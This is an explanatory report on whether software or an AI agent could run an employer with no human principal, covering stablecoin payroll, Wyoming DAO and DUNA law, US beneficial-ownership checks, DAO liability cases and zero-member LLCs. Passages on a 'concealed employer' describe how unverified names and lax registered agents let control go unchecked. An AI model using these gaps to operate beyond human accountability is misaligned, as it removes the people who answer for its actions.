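# Stablecoin payroll, DAO legal wrappers and identity checks: can an organization with no human behind it employ people at scale?

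## What an employer needs, and where a human is normally identified

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. It can write to suppliers and compare their quotes, but it needs to pay people to do physical work such as fitting a shelf or collecting a parcel. Any employer, human or not, needs the legal capacity to make a contract, a place to keep money, a way to send it, and workers who can spend what they receive. A conventional firm gets most of this through a bank, which will not open a business account until it knows which people own and control the business.

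Two developments make it reasonable to ask whether an employer still needs a bank. People can hold and send dollar-pegged stablecoins without one, and several jurisdictions now register organizations whose rules and funds are partly in software. Together, these developments raise the possibility of an employer with a legal name, a treasury and a payroll, but no human behind it. Whether such an employer could exist and pay large numbers of people depends a good deal on what "behind it" means.

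### Tokens, wallets and contracts

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Its issuer, such as Circle for USDC or Tether for USDT, is a company that creates the tokens, holds reserves against them and redeems them for ordinary money. The tokens are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and whoever has the secret key to an account can send tokens from it. If the user holds the key directly rather than through a company, the account is called a self-custodial wallet. The computers check that the right key signed a payment, but not who or what holds the key, so a program can hold one as easily as a person can.

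Many people instead leave their tokens with an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and holds customers' balances. An exchange is one kind of off-ramp, any way of turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money (an on-ramp is the reverse). Exchanges, like banks, carry out know-your-customer checks, the identification that a financial firm must complete before it serves someone. In June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes anti-money-laundering rules, joined four US banking regulators in proposing that stablecoin issuers do the same. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) would treat issuers as financial institutions and require them to run customer identification programs.

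A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves tokens according to its code. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014), an essay by a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes an early example in which a client wants to pay $500 for a website. The client puts the money into the contract, which locks it. When the website is finished, the builder requests the money, and the contract pays out if the client agrees. The builder can also give up the job and relinquish the funds. If the builder claims to have finished and the client disagrees, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. The contract needs a judge because its code can verify a signature but can't tell whether the website is any good. Physical work, such as putting up a shelf or cleaning a kitchen, raises the same problem and is probably even harder for code to check.

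A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group or fund whose rules and treasury run partly or wholly on smart contracts. On its own, it is just code and tokens. A legal wrapper is a registered legal entity that lets a DAO sign contracts, own property and limit its members' liability. Wyoming's law for DAO companies provides one.

### Automation at the centre, humans at the edges

Hiring people was part of the idea of a DAO from early on. The term grew out of "decentralized autonomous corporation", which, according to the article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, came into wider use among cryptocurrency enthusiasts in 2013 for a form of company whose tradable shares are tokens. Buterin generalized the idea in a 2014 essay. He described the ideal DAO as one that exists autonomously on the internet but relies heavily on hiring individuals for tasks the automaton cannot do.

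Buterin sorted organizations by whether humans or machines make the decisions (the centre) and do the work (the edges). A conventional organization has humans in both places. A factory robot has humans at the centre and machinery at the edge. A full AI would be automated throughout. Buterin describes DAOs as having "automation at the center, humans at the edges". They also have what he calls internal capital, meaning property of their own that they can use to reward people for doing things. A software employer with a human workforce fits this description closely.

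It is hard to tell a DAO from a plain decentralized organization, where human members make the decisions and the code only records and enforces them. Buterin conceded that the distinction is unclear, since people who control all the information going into a decision are in much the same position as people who make it. He proposed a test based on how collusion is regarded, which is as a fault in a DAO but as part of the design in a decentralized organization. Bitcoin, which Buterin was inclined to count as a DAO, did not clearly pass. In 2013 two versions of its software disagreed about a block of transactions and the ledger split. The operators of the mining pools, which add new blocks, agreed in a chat room to abandon one branch, and six hours later the other had overtaken it. Users accepted this, even though it meant that a handful of people were running Bitcoin during those hours.

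The word is now used more loosely. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, it refers to organizations that run as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, and the first to attract wide attention was TheDAO, a 2016 venture capital fund. Many organizations now called DAOs let token holders vote on proposals, which would make them decentralized organizations rather than DAOs in Buterin's scheme. The label alone is therefore poor evidence that no human is in charge. Buterin's essay also does not address how a DAO would satisfy a bank. It treats the legal system as a secondary aid, useful at most for protecting some physical property.

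### Three meanings of "human principal"

"No human behind it" could mean that nobody owns the organization, that nobody controls it, or that nobody answers for it in law. A natural person in any of these roles is a human principal. In a one-person business, the same person fills all three, but in larger ones different people can easily fill them. A shareholder may own a third of a company and never attend a meeting, while its chief executive may own nothing. A member of a general partnership can be liable for debts that another partner ran up. The separation can be even greater in a DAO, where the people who hold its tokens, those who can change its code and those a court would hold responsible may never have met.

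Legal scholars have started to address this for AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin identity" to mean tying every AI action to some human principal, much as know-your-customer rules tie transactions to identifiable persons. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and every act on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate. But the law would require identifiable humans to own it, and those owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

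This proposal allows extensive AI management but keeps a human as owner. Existing company law often requires a human in management instead. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. An organization might therefore have a human principal under one rule and lack one under another, so it matters which human each check is designed to find.

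### How a US bank identifies a company

Banks check who owns and controls the companies that hold accounts with them. In the United States, they do this under the customer due diligence rule, which FinCEN issued in 2016 and which has applied since 11 May 2018. Before then, banks did not have to know who owned or controlled these companies. According to FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), this let criminals and kleptocrats use the financial system anonymously.

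According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, the rule applies to federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and some futures firms. Cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers are not listed as such and fall under other rules. *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), lists the customers covered: corporations, limited liability companies, other entities created by a filing with a state office, general partnerships, and the foreign equivalents of all these. A DAO with a company as its wrapper is therefore treated like any other company. A DAO without a wrapper fits the list only if somebody regards its members as a general partnership, since a smart contract is not one of the listed entities.

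An individual has to open the account on the company's behalf. This person, who need not be a beneficial owner, gives the bank the beneficial owners' details and certifies, to the best of their knowledge, that the details are accurate. Software can now do some of the form-filling. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) describes a service through which an AI agent applies for a business account, with identity checks still part of the process.

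The rule defines "beneficial owner" in two parts. The ownership test covers each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity. In FinCEN's worked example, two holding companies each own half of the customer. Allan owns 30% of the customer through the first. Betty owns 20% through the first and 16⅔% through the second, for a total of 36⅔%. Carl and Diane each own 16⅔% through the second. The bank needs Allan's and Betty's names but not Carl's or Diane's. At most four people can reach the threshold, and there may be none. For example, a company with ten equal shareholders has no beneficial owner under this test, and neither does a company whose shares are held by a trust with a corporate trustee.

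A DAO whose tokens are spread over thousands of wallets could easily have no owners to identify under the ownership test too, assuming the bank treats the tokens as equity. The rule does not define equity interests or mention tokens. The nearest parallel in FinCEN's guidance is the pooled investment fund, for which a bank can skip the ownership test because holdings fluctuate so much that collecting the names would be impractical.

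Under the control test, by contrast, the bank must identify one individual "with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" every company that the rule covers, such as a chief executive, treasurer or managing member. Non-profit corporations and investment funds are exempt from the ownership test but must still name this person. FinCEN expects a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization runs and has access to information about its day-to-day operations. If a fund's manager is itself a company, the bank must find an individual responsible for that company. The bank therefore identifies between one and five beneficial owners for each company.

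The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, which is a Social Security number for most Americans and can be a passport number for a foreigner. It does not have to confirm every detail, but it must verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the person is, according to the examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* (the FFIEC is a council of federal bank regulators). If it cannot form that belief, its procedures should cover when to refuse the account, when to close it and when to file a suspicious activity report. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

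The bank's identity check is decent evidence that a real person with a real document has a connection to the account, but much weaker evidence that this person runs the company. The bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure. It may rely on what the customer's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the information. The named person does not have to appear, and a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough. FinCEN says that companies must name their ultimate owners and not "nominees" or "straw men", but it makes this the company's responsibility.

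The weakness matters more for a company managed by software. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes has the right title and would probably pass the identity check, yet hardly fits FinCEN's description of someone responsible for how the organization runs. The rule doesn't specify how much control is enough. But the bank must also understand the nature and purpose of the relationship and monitor the account for suspicious transactions, so an odd pattern of payments can later lead it to ask again who is in charge. A separate April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programs, which FinCEN (2026) summarized in a fact sheet, would keep ongoing due diligence as a requirement.

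### What changed in 2026

The original rule made banks identify a company's beneficial owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order issued on 13 February 2026, lets a bank do the check only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. Banks had complained for years that repeating the check was costly and achieved little, and for ordinary firms they were very likely right. The first check is as strict as before. But banks lose a routine chance to notice that control of a company has changed, which might have been useful when a person founded the company and software later took it over.

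On 17 November FinCEN proposed to make the relief a permanent part of the rule. The same proposal would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner, and would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). These changes would affect which people can easily serve as the named person, but a company would still have to name someone.

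Separately, the US government has largely stopped requiring companies to report the humans who own them. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to make most small US companies report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. An interim rule suspended that duty in March 2025, and a final rule, which U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August, ended it for US companies and US persons. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the rule took effect on 14 August, and only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction may still have to report, and then only their foreign owners.

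A US company that never opens an account with a bank or a broker is never checked under the customer due diligence rule, and it no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it. The bank account is therefore a more important checkpoint than it was when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, while stablecoins now offer a way to do without one.

### An open employer and a concealed one

There are two quite different employers that might try this, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

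An open employer complies with the law and discloses that software makes its decisions. It registers, tells its workers what they are working for, pays its taxes and names every human the law requires it to name. The legal question is whether it can meet these requirements with no human to name. At a US bank it cannot, because the control test requires the name of a person who controls the employer, and the employer could not truthfully give one. It could appoint a human manager with real authority, but it would then have a human principal.

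A concealed employer hides who or what is in charge by giving a false name or avoiding anyone who would ask for one. The law's requirements are clear enough in this case, but someone has to notice the concealment. Size probably hurts a concealed employer more than an open one. A thousand workers mean a lot more paperwork than ten for either employer, but the concealed one also has a thousand people who may wonder who their boss is, and a thousand streams of income that a bank or exchange may look into.

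The table uses an ordinary US company that pays its staff by bank transfer as the baseline for both. Nearly all identification of principals happens at the second step, and the later steps rely on it.

| Step | Who checks | Which human is identified | Human principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the company | The state, under its own company law | Depends on the state; a Delaware corporation's directors must be natural persons. No report of owners to FinCEN | Controller, where the law requires one |
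| Hold money | The company's bank | Each individual with 25% or more, if any, and always one control person | Owner and controller |
| Pay wages | The company's bank, which monitors the account | Nobody new on the employer's side, unless something looks wrong | Those already on file |
| Cash out | The worker's bank, when the worker opens an account | The worker | No |

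## What DAO company laws require

An employer run by software might first have to show that a human is involved when it registers. Wyoming has offered a company form for DAOs since July 2021, and since March 2022 its law has required at least one natural person to control the organization. But the filing doesn't have to name that person, and no official is responsible for checking that they exist.

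### The Wyoming DAO LLC

A Wyoming DAO is a limited liability company (LLC), so its members are not normally liable for its debts. An LLC becomes a DAO by stating that it is one in its articles of organization, the founding document it files with the state. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021), ordinary LLC law covers anything the supplement does not, and an existing LLC can convert by amending its articles. Lawmakers rewrote several clauses in 2022 and added a definition in 2023. CryptoSlate's profile, *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, which the trade publication checked against the statute in June 2026, lists no later amendments.

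The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-105* allows "any person" to form a DAO by signing the articles and delivering them to the secretary of state. The DAO needs only one member, who need not be the person who forms it. In company law "person" normally includes companies, so one company could sign the articles and another could be the sole member. An AI agent is not a person in this sense, so it could fill in the articles but could not sign them as the organizer.

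Every DAO must also keep a registered agent in Wyoming, meaning a person or firm with a local address that accepts legal papers for it. The founders can live anywhere. The DAO's name must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC", and the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), an FAQ for filers, adds that the name must also include the usual LLC wording. A worker who reads the employer's full name can therefore tell that it is a DAO, but not how much of it is automated.

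In most companies, the people in charge owe fiduciary duties, meaning they must act loyally and carefully on the company's behalf. Members of a Wyoming DAO owe no such duties by default, either to the organization or to other members, though they are still bound by the duty of good faith and fair dealing implied in contracts. The articles or operating agreement must carry a conspicuous notice that the DAO may reduce or eliminate fiduciary duties and restrict withdrawals. So a human member who controls a DAO has, by default, no duty to the organization to supervise its software carefully, though other laws may impose duties towards its workers.

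A DAO's members can be anonymous to the state. Unless the DAO's documents provide otherwise, anyone who acquires a token or other property carrying a voting or economic right becomes a member, and anyone who disposes of all such property stops being one. By default, members vote in proportion to the value of the digital assets they contributed. If three members contribute tokens worth $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, they have 60%, 30% and 10% of the votes, and the first can outvote the other two combined. If some members contributed no digital assets, each member gets one vote. The state needs no list of members to apply these rules, because the ledger records holdings by address rather than by name.

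Cost would not stop a person or a piece of software from setting up a large number of DAO companies in Wyoming. Filing costs $100, and the annual report costs $60, or 0.02% of the company's assets in the state if those exceed $300,000. A law firm quoted in *Senators Vow Crack-Down On Wyoming-Based LLC Fraud* (Madison, 2026) says a registered agent generally costs less than $250 a year.

### What the code must be able to do

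The original act allowed two kinds of DAO, member-managed and "algorithmically managed". On paper, the second kind came quite close to a company with no human manager, because management belonged to the smart contract unless the company's documents provided otherwise. The act didn't define "algorithmically managed" or set any standard for the code, except that someone had to be able to update it.

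The 2022 amendments abolished the two categories. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's official summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, DAOs now vary in how far members or algorithms manage them. Members can manage a DAO themselves or together with its smart contracts, but the smart contracts can't manage it alone. The articles must explain how the members will manage the organization and how much of the management will be algorithmic. The secretary of state's 2021 answers for filers, which describe a choice between human and algorithmic management, reflect the older law.

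The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) broadened the law's only technical requirement for code, so that every smart contract a DAO uses must be "capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". This excludes programs deliberately made unchangeable, which many people in cryptocurrency regard as the ideal. Taken literally, it would also prevent a DAO from paying wages through another firm's unchangeable contract, though lawmakers probably didn't intend that. The clause doesn't require testing or an outside audit, and it lets the DAO's own documents determine who can make changes. It doesn't guarantee a human override, since a second program could hold the power to upgrade the first.

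The articles must also give a public identifier for any smart contract that directly manages, facilitates or operates the DAO. In *Ambiguous Federal Regs On Digital An Opportunity For Wyoming, Says State Senator*, Jean (2023) reports that Senator Chris Rothfuss told a committee some early filers had supplied only a web page with a white paper on it. The Wyoming Legislature responded in *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) by defining the identifier as a public address that identifies a smart contract. If a filer leaves it out and does not supply it within 30 days, the secretary of state must dissolve the DAO. The DAO must also amend its articles whenever the code or the identifier changes. The state therefore has better information about which program runs a DAO than about which person does.

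When the documents conflict, the smart contract overrides the articles on most matters, and the articles override the operating agreement. If the articles require a human to approve every hire but the code pays new workers without approval, the code would prevail under the company's internal rules. However, the code cannot override the statute, which requires a human in control.

### Control by a natural person

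A Wyoming DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Lawmakers added this requirement in 2022, and it remains in the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* (2026). Under this clause, a company could own the whole DAO as long as a human controlled it.

The statute doesn't define control. Someone who alone can replace the code and move the treasury surely has it, while a holder of 1% of the votes surely doesn't. A DAO with a thousand human voters, none of whom can carry a vote alone, is a harder case. It is hard to point to "at least one" person in control, yet lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to dissolve every DAO with widely spread tokens, since they wrote the law to attract such organizations. A court would probably accept collective control by humans. It is much less clear how a court would treat a single human who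 has the power to stop the software but has never used it.

The Wyoming Legislature's committee draft *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) gives some evidence of what lawmakers had in mind. A staff comment in the draft describes a new petition process as a backstop for when the regular ways of dissolving a DAO fail, such as when no human remains in control of it. The draft would have had the secretary of state investigate each petition and respond within 90 days. The comment noted suggestions that the secretary might not be the right place to start, and offered alternative wording that sent petitions to a court instead.

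Any "interested party" can now petition a court to dissolve a DAO, and the court must order dissolution if it finds that one of the listed events has occurred, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*. The statute doesn't define an interested party, though a member or an unpaid worker would have a good argument for being one. The DAO must also file a statement of intent to dissolve as soon as possible after the event. That requirement makes little sense for a DAO that has lost its last human controller, because its software would have to start the dissolution. In practice, the rule depends on an outsider noticing that no human is in control and caring enough to go to court.

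The grounds for dissolution also include a full year in which the DAO approves no proposals and takes no actions, which an automated employer running a payroll would easily avoid. Another ground is the withdrawal of all members, so a company cannot use this legal form to keep operating without any.

### One filing, name by name

Suppose Dana sets up Shelfworks DAO LLC in Wyoming, and its software will hire people to fit shelves. She chooses a limited liability company on the state's website and selects "Decentralized Autonomous Organization" as an additional designation. She adds the DAO statement, the smart contract's address and the notice about members' duties. She then names a registered agent, signs as organizer and pays $100. The Wyoming Legislature's *Article 2*, which contains the general filing rules for LLCs, requires at least one person to sign as an organizer.

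Shelfworks must then give its registered agent the names and addresses of its officers, managers and people in similar positions, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State. It must also give the name, physical address and phone number of a natural person who can receive its messages. These details do not normally appear on the public record, but the company and the agent can agree to file them publicly. The Wyoming Legislature's *2021 Wyoming Statutes* (2021) requires the contact to be an officer, director, member, manager, managing partner or trustee of the company. A DAO with no human in any of these positions could not truthfully name a contact. But a person with a single membership token would seem to qualify, even if they control nothing.

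| Point in the process | Name supplied | Must it be a human's? | Who verifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer signs the articles | The signer | No, a company can sign | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Articles name the registered agent | The agent, with a Wyoming address | No | Commercial agents must register with the state |
| Articles identify the smart contract | None | No | The state dissolves the DAO if the identifier is missing after 30 days |
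| Agent records officers and managers | Each of them, if there are any | Not expressly | Nobody; the agent need not investigate |
| Agent records a contact | One person, with address and phone number | Yes | Nobody; the agent need not investigate |
| Members join or buy tokens | None | No | Nobody |
| A natural person controls the DAO | None | Yes | A court, if somebody petitions |

If Dana is the organizer, the contact and the controller, the agent has the right name on file. But she could also sign the articles, hand the upgrade key to someone else and leave. The Wyoming Legislature's *2019 Wyoming Statutes* (2019) required agents to update their records within 60 days of a change only until the company's first annual report. After that, the records had to be current only when each annual report was due, so between reports they could be many months out of date.

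### How far to trust the names

Wyoming's experience with ordinary LLCs suggests that an unverified name is weak evidence of a human principal. The registered agent is commonly the only individual named in the paperwork, and agents often know very little about the companies they represent, according to WyoFile's *Bad actors and abuse spur Wyoming lawmakers to consider tighter business regulations*. Commercial agents are often companies themselves and could represent one another, which sometimes left no human agent and no clear individual for officers to serve with court papers. A proposed rule in a document published by the Wyoming Legislature would have required a natural person at the end of each such chain.

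One office building in Sheridan, Wyoming, houses 26 commercial registered agents, which represent close to 300,000 of the state's 830,000 LLCs, according to Lodewyk, in *Amid legislation stalls, registered agent sites generate millions in state revenue*. Close to 42% of the fraud cases reported to Sheridan police over a year involved that building or one other address. A police captain said there are often no leads to pursue because no regulation requires agents to check that the businesses using them are valid. Most of these LLCs are not DAOs, and many are legitimate, but DAO LLCs use the same agents and filing system.

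Some of the names belong to real people who never agreed to their use. Madison reported that Senator Cale Case told colleagues about an 80-year-old woman in Lander whose address was listed in state records as the address of a registered agent for a company she had never heard of. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Business Filing Fraud Complaint Form* (2026) has separate boxes for people whose name or address a company used without consent. The state can act once it learns of a false filing, and a 2025 law lets it dissolve companies that gave their agents false information. Lodewyk found that the state dissolved nine that year, many for using names without authorization. Nine is very few in a register of 830,000, and they probably don't account for most of the false names.

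Lawmakers have tried to do more. A failed 2025 bill would have required commercial agents that filed ten or more documents a year to verify their identity with a driver's licence or state identity card. In 2026 the state Senate voted 23 to 8 for a bill that would have made agents record owners' names and addresses. Opponents argued that it would burden honest companies while bad actors continued to hide their identities. They had a point, because a false owner's name is no harder to supply than a false manager's name if nobody checks either. Money was probably a factor too. LLC filings brought the state $59.6 million in 2025, and the secretary of state predicted, without explaining the calculation, that the bill would reduce state revenue by $23.8 million.

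The owner bill failed in the House on 3 March. It would have done little about DAOs because it exempted any entity with more than 100 owners, which would include a DAO with widely held tokens. It would still have covered a two-person plumbing firm with no fixed premises in the state. The state has since stepped up inspections of agents, and *Secretary of State's Office Begins Targeted Audit of Commercial Registered Agents* (Wyoming Secretary of State, 2026) describes visits to Sheridan in March. But Sheridan police still get so many calls about LLC scams that they automatically direct complaints to the state attorney general, according to *Who is Riley Park?* (Lodewyk, 2026), and lawmakers were due to consider new safeguards on 11 December.

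### Who has used the form

Jean reported that nearly 500 DAOs had registered in Wyoming by January 2023. That is tiny next to the state's hundreds of thousands of ordinary LLCs. The figure counts registrations rather than active organizations, and it doesn't show how many DAOs employed anyone or how many let software make important decisions.

American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register in Wyoming in July 2021. It planned a payment system built on two tokens, Ducat for everyday payments and Locke for governance. It had human officers, including its chief executive, Marian Orr, a former mayor of Cheyenne. That September it applied to register the tokens with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC opened proceedings over the application in November 2021, and a year later it opened further proceedings to stop the planned offering. It alleged, among other things,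 that the company had left out required information about its business, management and finances. Wyoming had accepted the company without that information. A DAO can therefore exist under state law and still have to answer a federal regulator's questions about its management.

### Wyoming's nonprofit alternative

In March 2024 Wyoming's governor signed a bill creating a second legal form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA (Plural Policy, *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's*, 2024). It gives a large group legal standing without making it a company. As a nonprofit, a DUNA cannot pay its members dividends, but it can carry on a business and pay people for their work, so an employer could use it.

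The Wyoming Legislature's *SF0050* (2024), as introduced, requires a DUNA to have at least 100 members who have joined by mutual consent under an agreement. They can appoint administrators to carry out tasks at the members' direction. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. Ann. § 17-32-114* (2026), a DUNA whose membership falls below 100 may have to dissolve unless it qualifies as an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association. A lone founder with an AI agent could form a DAO LLC in an afternoon but would have to recruit 99 others to form a DUNA.

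This makes the DUNA a poor fit for an employer with no humans, although nobody inspects the members. An association with voting tokens can count the addresses that hold them, but one person can hold tokens at many addresses, and members can also be companies. The 100-member minimum is therefore better evidence of the kind of organization lawmakers had in mind than of how many humans belong to a particular DUNA.

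Drawing mainly on English law, Byrne (2024) explains in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section* that associations of this type traditionally file nothing with the government, and form and dissolve as their members wish. They are also hard to count, because a list of filings would miss any that never filed. Some well-known DAOs have adopted the form, including the one that governs Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency trading system, whose token holders voted for it in 2025.

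### The Marshall Islands

Unlike Wyoming, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific republic, requires identity checks when a DAO registers. Its Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act of 2022 lets a DAO register as a for-profit or nonprofit LLC, with votes and membership recorded on a blockchain. Founders and anyone with 25% or more of the governance rights must go through a know-your-customer check, in which somebody compares their name with an identity document.

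The 25% threshold matches the ownership test in the US bank rule, and it too may identify no one when every holding is small. The founder is then the only person the check is certain to identify, and may have sold every token by the time the DAO starts hiring. The Marshall Islands check is clearly stronger than Wyoming's for a new organization with one dominant person, but it mostly establishes who started the organization once it is older and its tokens are scattered.

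A Marshall Islands DAO could not add a Wyoming registration, because Wyoming's secretary of state cannot issue a certificate of authority to a foreign DAO. An employer that wanted Wyoming's legal form would have to set up a new company there.

### What happens without a wrapper

A DAO does not have to register anywhere, but US courts have been unwilling to treat an unregistered DAO as mere software that nobody can sue. Two federal cases in California show who can be held liable.

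The first case began with bZeroX, a company that ran a blockchain system for trading with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO that later took the name Ooki, and told its community that the change would help protect the system from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO, alleging that it offered illegal trading services and had no customer identification program. The same day, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and the two founders for $250,000. In the settlement, it treated the founders as personally liable members of an unincorporated association because they had voted with Ooki tokens they held. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that liability should not depend on whether a token holder had voted.

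In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the case against the DAO itself, the court first had to decide whether the DAO could be sued and how it could be served. The CFTC had used the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick accepted this as adequate service, since the forum discussion showed that token holders knew about the lawsuit. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association under California law because its token holders shared a purpose and acted under a common name. He also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, as identifiable token holders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent trading ban. The judgment was against the association and did not make each token holder pay.

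*Samuels v. Lido DAO* put individual participants at greater risk. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, alleging that the tokens were unregistered securities. The investors he named as defendants argued that Lido was not a legal entity and that they were not its partners. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to.

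The judge found that Samuels had plausibly alleged that three of the four investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, took a meaningful part in running Lido, so the claims against them as partners could proceed. The judge dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege enough involvement. At this stage the judge took Samuels's allegations as true and did not decide whether anyone owed Samuels money. Partners are generally liable for all of a partnership's debts, which for an employer would include unpaid wages.

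The two cases make an unregistered DAO an unattractive way for humans to avoid responsibility for a payroll, because anyone who votes on its business may be a principal, in the sense of being legally responsible for it, without having signed anything. The cases are much less useful against a treasury that a program controls alone. Both legal theories depend on finding two or more persons who acted together, and in both cases the regulator or plaintiff had known people and firms to pursue.

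## Whether a company can exist with no human owner or manager

The token holders in the Ooki and Lido cases faced claims because no company stood between them and the DAO. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that, conversely, a properly registered company can exist after every human has left it. He thinks the ordinary company law of some US states already permits this. If he is right, a software employer could use the same legal form as a two-person plumbing firm, without needing a DAO statute or a new kind of legal person.

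In 1986, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that becomes ownerless by buying back all of its own shares. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) described a program that runs a network of vending machines. When someone installs or restocks a machine, the program verifies that the work is complete and pays them in Bitcoin. The program can keep its own takings because Bitcoin requires no bank account or identity check. Bitcoin gave software a way to hold money but not the capacity to make a contract, which Bayern looked for in LLC law.

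### How the founder leaves

An LLC's owners are its members, and its operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a four-step technique for creating an LLC with no members. First, a founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. Second, the founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular piece of software determines. Third, the founder transfers to the LLC any hardware the software runs on and any intellectual property in the software. Finally, the founder withdraws. The LLC then has no members, but its operating agreement still makes the software's decisions the company's decisions.

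Suppose Dana had set up Shelfworks this way, as an ordinary LLC. The software offers a fitter $80 to put up a shelf, and the fitter accepts. The contract is between the fitter and Shelfworks. The software has no rights under it, because the law treats the software as equipment that Shelfworks owns. If Shelfworks doesn't pay, the fitter can sue the company and try to collect from its treasury, but there is no owner to complain to.

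The software can be fairly simple. Bayern's examples include a broker for online storage and an escrow agent. But it needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one can lose by default. He suggested putting a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend the company. In 2014 he thought AI was probably not capable of deciding how to respond to a lawsuit, but that is much less of an obstacle now.

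Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC, or that an LLC can own computers. A possible objection is that a promise in the operating agreement to do whatever a program outputs is too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the wording as precise as necessary. Most of the disagreement is about the founder's withdrawal.

### The 90-day rule

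The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act as a model statute for US states to adopt. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. Several states have adopted it, and on a plain reading Shelfworks would dissolve after about three months in any of them.

Bayern accepts that the 90-day rule exists but argues that a founder can opt out of it. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. That list includes a member's right to ask a court for dissolution because of fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could point to a newer official comment, which describes the act's grounds for dissolution as default rules except where a court or the state orders the dissolution.

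Bayern is probably right that an operating agreement can change the 90-day limit on how long an LLC can go without members. It is less clear that the drafters meant to let founders abolish the limit. The period is useful in ordinary companies. In one of Bayern's examples, a family holds its assets in an LLC, and when the second parent dies, the children have 30 days to decide whether to become members. Nobody wants the company to dissolve while it has no members. The act also lets people form "shelf" companies without members and keep them until they are needed. In both cases, the gap is meant to end when a member joins. A judge could easily accept an agreement that extended the gap to 180 days but reject one that made it permanent.

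States also differ on whether an LLC can exist without members. According to Bayern, Virginia's statute in 2019 let people create an LLC with no members and set no default limit on how long it could stay that way. Minnesota had the 90-day rule, but the 90 days could start only after a first member had joined. In New York, an LLC dissolved as soon as it had no members, with some exceptions.

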